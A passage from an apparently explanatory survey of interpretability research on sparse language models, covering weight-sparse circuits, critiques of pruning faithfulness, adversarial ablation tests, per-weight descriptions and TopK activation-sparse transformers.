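The diagram leaves out the feedforward neurons that the model used. The six channels it describes have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. The researchers thought it would be hard to trace this circuit without examples of the task.

The researchers could explain the third circuit only in outline. It tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns its value. When the name appears again, a second head matches it to that copy and retrieves the type. The circuit uses seven attention channels, with 100 edges connecting them to the rest of the network.

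### Why zeros save so little time

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an equally capable dense one because the chips that run language models are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. In principle, a model with only a thousandth of its weights nonzero should be very fast on hardware that could skip the multiplications by zero.

On recent Nvidia chips, these blocks can measure up to 128 by 256. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero and the non-zero weights are scattered at random, a block of that size contains about 33 of them. Hardly any blocks are empty, so the chip has to process nearly all the zeros as well.

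The chips also have general-purpose circuits that can handle weights individually, but these are much slower. Gao and colleagues put their speed on Nvidia's H100 at about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the block-based circuits. By that ratio, skipping the zeros should be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are non-zero. In practice, it was faster only below 1%. Some chips can also exploit a regular pattern with two zeros in every four weights, but this at most doubles the speed, and the researchers usually gained less.

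Training these models is even harder to speed up than running them. To choose which weights to keep at each step, the method computes an update for every weight, including those currently at zero, which requires multiplying two dense matrices. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, and discarding most of them made training worse. Starting with a dense model adds more computation. The faster routines didn't work with the training setup, and the researchers chose to spend their time on experiments rather than rebuild it.

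They consider these engineering problems solvable, but don't expect sparse models to catch up with dense ones. Even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra wiring to bring each weight from anywhere in memory to the right place, which would leave less room for arithmetic.

Some of the inefficiency comes from training rather than hardware, because training leaves many neurons dead, taking up space but contributing nothing. The researchers set a minimum of four nonzero weights per neuron to prevent this, but the minimum raised the loss and may have kept some useless neurons alive. They weren't sure they would use it again.

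They also struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed this size limit and the cost of training as unsolved.

Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to train leading models this way. In a forum post announcing the work, Gao said the main goal was a fully understood model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. In a reply to the post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since the circuitry behind a model's goals and principles would presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that even if the method worked on more capable models, their circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large, and some behaviour may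 have no simple description.

### Bridges to a dense model

Because dense models need so much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the finished dense model, placing a pair of translators, called a bridge, before every attention and feedforward layer. One translator converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse.

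Besides the usual loss for predicting code, training penalises two kinds of error. The first is the difference between a translated activation and the other model's actual activation. The second is the difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. A model with four layers has eight attention and feedforward parts, and each could come from either model, which gives $2^8 = 256$ possible mixtures. To save compute, training uses only runs with a single crossing.

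The researchers then tested whether changing one readable channel in a sparse model had the expected effect on the dense model. They ran two trials, using the same four-layer dense model but a different sparse model in each.

In the first trial, the prompt contained a double-quoted string. The researchers took a channel that encodes the quote type, moved its activation towards the value for a single quote, and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

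The second trial used a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which normally end in a colon. The prompt ended in `return True`, so a new line should come next. When the researchers shifted the channel's value towards its value for `while True`, the dense model became more likely to produce a colon, though the effect was weaker than in the first trial.

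These results suggest that the dense model represents the same two properties and that the bridges can locate them, but they don't show that the dense model uses these properties in the same way as the sparse model. The researchers chose both channels by hand and describe the trials as preliminary. They also point out that a bridge can be seen as a kind of sparse autoencoder, so the problem of translation error applies here too.

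The losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens had a correlation of 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 between two dense models trained from different starting weights. This is only indirect evidence that sparse and dense models behave alike, because two models can predict the same tokens poorly for different reasons.

Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged sparse models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusals, which would need less compute than explaining everything a model does. OpenAI describes two ways to limit the compute needed, extracting sparse circuits from dense models or finding more efficient training methods. Yan and colleagues have since taken the first approach by decomposing weights that are already trained, and have tried it on a single feedforward matrix of a model with 27 billion parameters.

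## Tests of the circuits found in weight-sparse models, 2026

A pruned circuit can perform a task well and still work differently from the full model. Nothing in Gao and colleagues' search requires the chosen nodes to behave as they do in the full model. Jacob Drori, a researcher in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, repeated the work on smaller models and posted the results in February 2026 as *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori had reason for concern because earlier studies had used similar on/off switches to get good performance on vision tasks from networks with random weights. Those networks had learned nothing, so the search must have created the performance. The search can select from many possible circuits, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten nodes out of 1,000.

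### Repeating the experiment with stories

Drori trained two-layer transformers on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, and the other three had between one weight in 64 and one in 500 non-zero. There were three tasks:

| Task | Example | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | "when leo ran to the beach, he" | "he" or "she", to match the name |
| Two names | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him" | "him" or "her", to match the first name |
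| Question mark | "why do you want that key?" | A question mark or a full stop |

The main finding held up on the first two tasks, where the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a smaller margin. The comparison is rough because Drori didn't match the models' numbers of non-zero weights, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.4 million.

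The circuits also looked readable. In the question-mark circuit, one node is positive on words such as "do" and "why" and negative on pronouns, and an attention head gives more weight to earlier tokens. The signal is therefore positive for "do you" and negative for "you do", which is a sensible way to recognise a question.

The original method set removed nodes to their average, but Drori set them to zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits. One reader replied that they had generally found the opposite in their own experiments.

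### Four signs of unfaithful circuits

Drori first tried a nonsense task. It used the prompts from the pronoun task, but the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the target word a probability above 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size carries some information. But a small circuit with a low loss doesn't prove that the full model follows the rule. Part of the nonsense circuit may be genuine, since both tasks depend on telling male names from female ones.

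One pruned pronoun circuit also fails to show that the full model attends to the name. In the full model, the head used by this circuit attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contains no queries or keys for this head, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so their average over the sentence mostly reflects the name.

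Individual nodes also changed their behaviour once pruning had removed most of their inputs:

| Node from | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| A two-name circuit, first layer | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| A two-name circuit, second layer | Shows the gender of the first name at the last token | Doesn't depend on the first name at the last token |
| A question-mark circuit | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Doesn't distinguish questions at the last token |

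The change in the first row may be fairly harmless, since the node's value seems to be higher for male names than for female ones in both models. In the other two rows, the node can't have the same function in the full model as in the circuit.

The last test used a kind of prompt that had not been used in pruning. In the two-name task, Drori pruned with prompts in which the names always had opposite genders. On such prompts, the correct pronoun can be found equally well by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. For "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", matching Leo's gender gives "him", while choosing the opposite of Alex's gives "her".

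The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used only the second rule and gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. Adding such prompts to the pruning data would presumably prevent this mistake, but a researcher would have to think of adding them.

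### How normalisation favours small circuits

One cause may be the layer normalisation just before the model's output. As in the SoLU models, it divides its input by a measure of the input's overall size. Pruning removes most of what the nodes write to the residual stream, so that measure shrinks and the normalisation enlarges what is left.

Suppose that 20 nodes each add 1 in the direction that favours the right answer, and that everything else adds up to 40 in a perpendicular direction. The total has a length of $\sqrt{20^2+40^2} \approx 44.7$, so after division by the length the right answer gets $20/44.7 \approx 0.45$. A pruned model might keep two of the 20 nodes and a tenth of the rest:

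$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2+4^2}} \approx 0.45 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \frac{2}{44.7} \approx 0.045$$

On the left, the pruned model uses a tenth of the nodes and gets the same result as the full model. On the right, the pruned model has to divide by the full model's number, and the two nodes contribute very little.

Drori tested this by saving the full model's divisors for each batch of text and using them in the pruned model. Circuits became much larger at the same loss, as the explanation predicts. On the two-name task, the change made circuits from one sparse model generalise better to same-gender prompts, but circuits from a smaller sparse model generalise worse. These opposite results could be partly luck, since all 100 runs for each model used a single group of settings. Drori still thinks freezing the divisors is right in principle.

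### What the criticism covers

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and says the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. However, the main evidence for that training is that it produces smaller circuits, and this finding comes from the same kind of pruning. Drori therefore suggests finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

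The criticism also applies less directly to Gao and colleagues' published circuits, which came from larger models and used averages instead of zeros. Drori thought in hindsight that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit also correctly predicted mistakes that the full model makes on new kinds of input, a test much like the one that Drori's two-name circuits failed.

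A better measure is hard to find. Drori tried counting how many of a model's 20 most important nodes appeared in the circuit, measuring a node's importance by how much the loss rose when it was removed. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active on nearly every input, and Drori suspected that they only keep activations at their usual levels, much as a constant would.

### Removing the other nodes in the worst combination

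In the discussion below the post, a researcher who works on splitting trained weights into components proposed a stricter test. Ordinary pruning removes every node outside the circuit at once, so it can exploit nodes whose effects cancel. Suppose that a circuit contains only node A, which adds 2 to the score of the right answer. Outside it, B adds 5 and C subtracts 5:

| Nodes removed | Score of the right answer |
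|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| B and C | 2 |
| B only | −3 |
| C only | 7 |

Removing both B and C leaves the score unchanged, but removing only B changes it, so the score does not depend on A alone. If B and C played no part, removing either or both would leave the score unchanged.

A real model has too many combinations of node removals to test them all, so stochastic ablation samples them at random. Adversarial ablation searches for the combination that raises the loss most, by adjusting the switches in the direction that makes the circuit fail. The proposal requires the same removals for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise the search can exploit random noise on individual inputs and break even a faithful circuit. Adversarial ablation should also make frozen divisors unnecessary, probably because the search can leave other nodes on, keeping the residual stream near its normal size.

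Drori suspected a similar problem in recent work on neuron circuits by Arora and colleagues but hadn't checked. However, they chose neurons by their estimated effects instead of searching directly for a low loss. Drori expects methods that use estimated effects to be more faithful, but this also needs testing.

### Six components or 150

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested the stricter standard on an ordinary four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 active components, each of which reads one direction and writes another. For each input, a second network estimates how necessary each component is, from 0 to 1. Training then checks the estimates by multiplying each component by a number $m$:

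$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

Here $v_c$ and $u_c$ are the directions that component $c$ reads and writes, and $g_c$ is its estimated necessity. The formula omits a small remainder. A component with $g_c = 1$ has to stay, while one with $g_c = 0$ can take any strength from 0 to 1. The model's predictions should stay nearly the same both for random values of $m$ and for the most harmful values that a search can find.

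One of their examples is "The princess lost her crown", in which the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for a circuit behind this prediction in two ways. Removing everything else at once led to a circuit of six components. Requiring the circuit to survive random and adversarial ablation led to one of 150. The table gives the probability of "her" with each:

| Treatment of the other components | Six components | 150 components |
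|---|---|---|
| Remove them all | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Weaken them at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Search for the most harmful combination | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Random ablation was not enough to expose the small circuit. A 14-component circuit that the researchers found using random ablation alone also fell below 0.0005 in the adversarial test.

The six components form two pathways that match the two strongest in the large circuit almost exactly, so they are not an artefact of the search. One pathway carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other responds to the verb "lost". The six components also give the right answer when "lady" replaces "princess". But they leave out most of the computation, and it is a warning sign that they are much more confident of "her" than the full model is.

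A second example shows how this could mislead someone tracing a decision. Given an opening angle bracket and some text, the full model predicts the closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing the circuit's output components in one attention layer reduces this to 0.015, so the layer is essential. But when every component outside the circuit has been removed, removing the same layer leaves the probability at about 1. Under adversarial ablation, the probability falls to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

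The stricter standard makes circuits much harder to read, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to understand all 150 components. It is also unclear how strict the test should be. Their decomposition held up moderately well against 20 steps of adversarial search but failed completely against 160. They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that a researcher might realistically make, because a long enough search can exploit noise in parts of the network that hardly matter. Yan and colleagues, who tried the method on single feedforward matrices, found that its original version didn't reproduce the model closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits.

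This experiment used a model with dense weights, so it doesn't show how much a weight-sparse model's circuits would grow under the same test.

### Comparing circuits between models

Different circuits may preserve the same behaviour equally well. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared circuits as lists of items, dividing the number of items two lists share by the number of distinct items across both lists. Two lists of ten that share eight items score 8/12, or 0.67.

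The ten most used attention heads in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights at zero had an average overlap of 0.666. Many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by the heads' order in the model, which favoured the same heads both times. With random tie-breaking, the overlap dropped to 0.028, so the original figure is not good evidence that the two models work alike. The overlap for groups of connections was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random selection.

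Extracting a circuit twice from the same model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the random baseline of 0.75 to 0.77 in the 75% sparse model. These models were far less sparse than Gao and colleagues' sparsest, so their circuits may be less distinct.

Other results from the same experiment suggest that the circuits include nodes that matter for combining rules, though much more in some tasks than in others. For proofs that combined two rules, Sheng and Fu removed the nodes that appeared in the circuit for the combined proof but not in the circuits for the separate rules. In the 75% sparse model, accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher.

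### Asking when each weight matters

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim studied when each individual weight in feedforward layers matters, rather than searching for circuits. They used general text instead of choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, ran the model, and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess at when the weight matters. One program checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

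To score a description, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the description applies. Recovery is the share of the damage that this repairs. Inverse is the share repaired by restoring the weight everywhere else:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{applies}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{elsewhere}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

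Each $L$ is the model's loss. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. If restoring the weight where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it elsewhere lowers the loss to 2.0008, inverse is 0.2. The final score is the smaller of recovery and one minus inverse, so here it is 0.8. A weight passes at 0.75.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rejected any description that covered more than half of the text, because one that applied everywhere would have perfect recovery without being informative. A description that applied to a random 40% of positions would score about 0.4, so the limit keeps the scores of such random descriptions at or below 0.5.

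With 100 attempts per weight, some descriptions will fit one sample of text by chance. The researchers therefore divided the text into 12 parts. They wrote and chose the description on the first part and tested it on others. For the robust rate, a weight had to pass on average across ten unseen parts, by a margin that chance was unlikely to explain. The table gives the share of sampled non-zero weights that passed:

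| Model | Same text | One unseen part | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The stricter test lowered every figure but widened the relative gap between sparse and dense models. An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which matches the rates on one unseen part. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions shifted the absolute figures by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

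Weights in dense models usually have smaller effects, which makes them harder to describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim still found the same order when they compared weights with effects of similar size. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the robust test.

Examining a neuron's weights can reveal distinctions that its activation does not show. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and its nine non-zero incoming weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech. Some of its weights raise its activation on words such as "whispered", while others lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed". But 66 of its 86 non-zero incoming weights had effects too small to analyse.

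### What the weight descriptions leave out

About 85 to 90% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models failed the robust test. Some may have a clear role that a short program can't express, such as responding to any phrase that refers to a person. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when the program could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use up to eight earlier tokens. The true share of describable weights could therefore be higher.

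Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but they include the parameters that are zero. In a model with 99% of its weights at zero, the claim would be true even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights.

A description such as "after the word import" identifies when a weight matters, but not what the weight changes there or how it combines with other weights to produce an answer, so a set of such descriptions isn't yet a decision path. The method also removes only one weight at a time. If two weights can substitute for each other, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant even though the model needs one of them.

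## Layers that let only a few neurons fire, 2025 and 2026

Weight-sparse training limits the number of connections in a model, but many neurons can still be active on the same token. In 2025 and 2026, two other groups trained language models with dense weights and used TopK to limit how many activations could be non-zero at once. Someone tracing a decision through such a model has only a few active units to follow for each token, although each unit still has dense connections.

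### A fixed number of active units

TopK fixes how many activations can be non-zero, while an L1 penalty lowers them all towards zero, by the same amount in the simplest case. The table compares the two for a layer of four neurons, with K = 2 and a penalty that subtracts 1:

| Activations | With TopK | With L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 0.5, 0.2 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 0, 0 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
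| 2, 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 2, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK keeps at most two activations and leaves them at full size. L1 shrinks all the activations, and the number that survive depends on the input. A fixed limit is convenient for tracing but doesn't adapt to the input. In the second row, TopK removes two fairly strong activations, and in the third it keeps a weak one that may be unnecessary.

A neuron outside the top K also gets no gradient from that input, so training can't adjust it. If it is never in the top K, it stays dead. Soft penalties can also leave neurons dead, as happened in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), which used an L1 penalty on feedforward activations to make models faster.

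*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) combines the two kinds of pressure. It trains sparse autoencoders on the outputs of image models, using TopK plus an L1 penalty on the activations that TopK is about to discard. In the second row above, this penalty would push the 3 and the 2 towards zero and leave the 5 and the 4 alone. Adding the penalty made the images that activated each feature more alike in all 18 combinations of model, data set and K, and the autoencoders rebuilt their inputs about as accurately as they did without it.

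Ordinary transformers already have fairly sparse activations if they use ReLU. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, found that about half the activations in Google's language model T5-Base were non-zero at the start of training and about 3% at the end, or roughly 90 of the 3,072 neurons in each layer. When they added TopK to the feedforward layers of a version with 3 billion parameters and kept 128 neurons, accuracy fell by only about 0.3%. They were interested in speed and robustness and didn't test whether the neurons became easier to interpret. Sparse activations don't guarantee this, since Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even in models with one neuron active at a time.

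### Sparse channels between layers

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied TopK to the output of each transformer layer, not to the hidden neurons in its feedforward part. They call the entries of this output "neurons", but the entries are channels of the residual stream. TopK keeps or zeroes each channel individually, which makes channels natural units to examine, as neurons are in an ordinary transformer. The hidden neurons remain unconstrained, and it is still hard to trace how a feedforward layer turns one set of active channels into the next.

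The models had the same basic design as Llama, with 8, 16 or 24 layers and 1,024 or 2,048 channels, of which 64 could be active. Takahashi and colleagues trained them on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. Standard training methods suit dense models, so they introduced the limit gradually:

$$y = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{TopK}(f(x))$$

Here $f$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and $\alpha$ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first fifth of training. An activation of 2 outside the top 64 counts as 2 at first, as 0.5 when $\alpha$ reaches 0.25, and as 0 once $\alpha$ reaches 0.

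The last two layers stayed dense. In tests on an 8-layer model, perplexity on held-out web pages was 19.40 with no dense layers, 17.06 with one and 16.13 with two, compared with 14.67 for an ordinary model. On Wikipedia text the order was reversed, and perplexity rose from 44.93 with no dense layers to 71.23 with two. The dense layers also leave a gap in any trace, because they turn the sparse channels into a prediction.

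### A claim of no material loss

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the constraint "does not materially degrade language-model performance". Their own results for the largest models, with 24 layers and 2,048 channels, don't support this:

| Measure | Dense | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out web pages | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 11.73 | 21.98 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 64.06% | 32.62% |
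| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 29.52% | 21.42% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 37.49% | 27.90% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 38.81% | 35.11% |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 53.20% | 52.33% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science facts) | 25.40% | 27.80% |

On ARC-Easy the TopK model lost nearly half its score, though Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences in accuracy as just a few points. Guessing gets about 25% on ARC and HellaSwag, which usually offer four answers, so the TopK model did little better than chance on HellaSwag and worse than chance on ARC's harder science questions. Accuracy changed least on Winogrande and OpenBookQA, where the dense model was already close to guessing.

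Extra layers also helped the TopK models much less. Going from 8 to 24 layers lowered the dense model's perplexity from 11.22 to 9.33, but the TopK model's only from 12.32 to 11.63. This may be because so few channels carry information from one layer to the next. Raising K recovered little of the loss, though. In an 8-layer model with 1,024 channels, perplexity was 16.13 with 64 active channels and still 15.81 with 512, so most of the gap from the dense model's 14.67 must have another cause. (Accuracy figures from these smaller tests are unreliable, because several rows that should differ are identical.)

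Adding channels helped more. An 8-layer TopK model with 3,072 channels had a perplexity of 10.91, slightly better than the dense model with 2,048. In a later paper in Japanese with the same title, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) gave the TopK models three times as many channels as the dense ones. With 24 layers, the TopK model predicted text better than the dense model, but its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 36.42% against 37.69%. On ARC-Easy it was ten points behind, at 47.05% against 57.37%.

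### Do the channels have clearer meanings?

To measure how selective a channel is, Takahashi and colleagues averaged its activation for each token in the vocabulary, scaled the averages to sum to 1, and computed their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_d p_d \ln p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is token $d$'s share. A channel that responds equally to $n$ tokens and to no others has an entropy of $\ln n$. In the dense 24-layer model, entropy was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the early layers, dropped in the middle layers and rose again to between 8 and 9 near the end. In the TopK models, it was between 6 and 7 in every layer except the two dense ones, where it rose sharply. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an entropy of 9 corresponds to about 8,100 equally represented tokens, and 6.5 to about 670. The difference is large, though a channel that is zero on most inputs is likely to have a lower entropy anyway.

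Hundreds of tokens could still be unrelated, so Takahashi and colleagues took the tokens that activate each channel most, compared the meanings of every pair, and measured how spread out the similarities were. This "semantic entropy" fell from 4.3 or 4.4 in the dense model to between 3.0 and 3.7. However, it reflects how varied the similarities are, not how high, so a set of equally unrelated tokens could score as low as a set of synonyms.

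Steering gives more direct evidence. Takahashi and colleagues picked channels with low semantic entropy, labelled them by hand, and added a constant of 5 to 30 to one channel at every token while the model continued "Once upon a time". A channel labelled "science" led to a story about scientists, and one labelled "history" led to a passage about Romans and Greeks. The "work" channel led to a repetitive description of a power plant and its engines, and the "number" channel led to a stream of number words without sentences. Single channels can change what the model writes about, but these are chosen examples, and they don't give a success rate.

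Researchers can also follow the same channel across layers and stages of training. Early in training, the "work" channel responded selectively to the word "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers. With sparse autoencoders, researchers would have to train a new one for each layer and each stage of training, then guess which features correspond. Takahashi and colleagues followed the channel to study how it developed, but they did not trace how the model reached any particular answer.

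### Eight neurons out of 8,192

In October 2026, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, applied TopK to the hidden neurons themselves:

$$\text{Feedforward}(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(W_1 x))$$

The layer's output is then a sum of at most K columns of $W_2$, each multiplied by one neuron's activation. The other activations are exactly zero, so later normalisation can't amplify them, as it can the small activations in Elhage and colleagues' SoLU models.

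Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 five-layer models on about 4.9 billion tokens of simple children's stories. The residual stream had 256 channels, and each feedforward layer had $M \times 256$ neurons. They tried seven widths, from $M = 1$ to $M = 64$, with K set to 8, 16, 32 or 64 or with no limit. Every 1,000 steps, they gave new random weights to neurons that were almost never active, but 22.9% of the neurons were still dead with $M = 64$ and K = 8. For their main experiments they chose $M = 32$ and K = 8, which gives 8,192 neurons per layer, of which 3.5% were dead.

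To score the neurons, they sampled 100 and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, describe each one. Using only the description, the model then had to distinguish ten new passages that activated the neuron from ten that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
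| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Width alone therefore explains only a small part of the improvement. The researchers also looked at 20 randomly chosen neurons and found a recognisable concept for each. For example, one responds to planning verbs, one to loud noises, and one to the lesson a character learns at the end of a story.

The test passages favoured strong activations, so the scores are less informative about weak ones. Weak activations had made Elhage and colleagues doubt their own readable neurons. In the 20 examples, some weak activations fit the neuron's apparent meaning and others don't. The "lesson" neuron still responds to phrases such as "learned that" at about a tenth of its peak activation. Another neuron responds to the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising, but it also responds weakly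 to ordinary words such as "it" and "in".

These results don't contradict Bricken and colleagues, whose argument for polysemantic neurons applied to models with fewer neurons than features. Children's stories contain relatively few concepts, so 8,192 neurons may be enough for most of them. A model trained on text about every subject would need far more. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their small models can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

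### Why Jack wants something to eat

Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98.3%. With at most eight neurons active per layer, no more than 40 are active at any one token, or 400 over the whole prompt if each word is one token. Korznikov and colleagues ranked the neurons by their effect on the prediction and searched for a small set that preserved it with all the others at zero. They needed 11:

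1. In the first layer, some neurons respond to the individual words "for", "something" and "to".
2. Also in the first two layers, other neurons represent a hungry character and a character with a name.
3. In the last three layers, neurons make verbs more likely, and "eat" in particular.

Together, the 11 neurons indicate a hungry, named character looking for something to do, so the next word should be a verb about food. Keeping only these neurons gives "eat" a probability of about 94%. Removing them leaves it at about 19%, while removing 11 random neurons barely changes it.

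The researchers checked the label of the hunger neuron by setting its activation to −5 times its usual value. This made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. The change fits the label, although ReLU prevents the neuron from having a negative activation in normal use.

The circuit contains only feedforward neurons. Attention, which stays intact throughout, has to carry the information that Jack is hungry from the word "hungry" to the end of the sentence, and the 11 neurons don't explain how it does this. The weights are also dense, so each neuron still takes input from all 256 channels.

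Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 more prompts, all with a next word that the model predicted with a probability of at least 80%. Here faithfulness is the probability of the word with the circuit alone, divided by its probability in the full model. Completeness is the same ratio with only the circuit removed, so lower is better. The table shows some of the smallest circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.95:

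| Predicted word | Neurons | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 0.956 | 0.198 |
| table | 19 | 0.961 | 0.008 |
| treasure | 12 | 0.954 | 0.606 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.961 | 0.905 |
| door | 49 | 0.952 | 0.016 |

The median circuit had 12 neurons, and only one of the 16 prompts had no such circuit of 50 neurons or fewer. But for six of the 15 circuits found, removing the circuit left more than a fifth of the word's probability. For "mirror", three neurons are sufficient but hardly necessary, because other neurons support the same answer. A person who read only those three would have an accurate but incomplete account of how the network reached the answer.

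These circuits have far fewer neurons than the roughly 200 that Arora and colleagues needed in Llama, but each covers a single prompt in a tiny model. Korznikov and colleagues also give no circuit sizes for their dense models. Their search removes all the neurons outside the circuit at once, which can make a small circuit look more faithful than it is, as Bushnaq and colleagues found with their six-component circuit.

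### How much width replaces lost activations

Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of all 35 models:

$$\text{loss} = 1.696 \times M^{-0.038} \times K^{-0.015}$$

Both exponents are negative, so the loss falls as the layer gets wider or as more neurons can be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by $8^{0.015} \approx 1.03$. To cancel that, the width has to grow by a factor $r$ with

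$$r^{0.038} = 8^{0.015}, \qquad r = 8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$$

An eightfold cut in active neurons therefore needs about 2.3 times the width. The ends of the exponents' 95% confidence intervals give factors between 1.9 and 3.0. The formula is also approximate. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, and the actual loss was 1.466. That error is more than half the size of the effect of cutting K from 64 to 8.

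The factor of 2.3 compares one sparse model with another. The main sparse model had eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same loss. It has to compute the weighted sums of all 8,192 neurons to find the eight largest. Even if a program then skipped the zeros, the sparse layer would need about four times as many multiplications as the dense one. Korznikov and colleagues hope to avoid this by routing tokens to experts, which lets a layer grow without a matching increase in compute.

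### Checking transcoders against known neurons

The vectors that make up each layer's output in the sparse model are known, so researchers can use the model to check whether an autoencoder or a transcoder finds the right features. Korznikov and colleagues trained both tools on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and K = 8, like the layer itself. For every neuron, they then found the feature whose outgoing weights were closest in direction to the neuron's.

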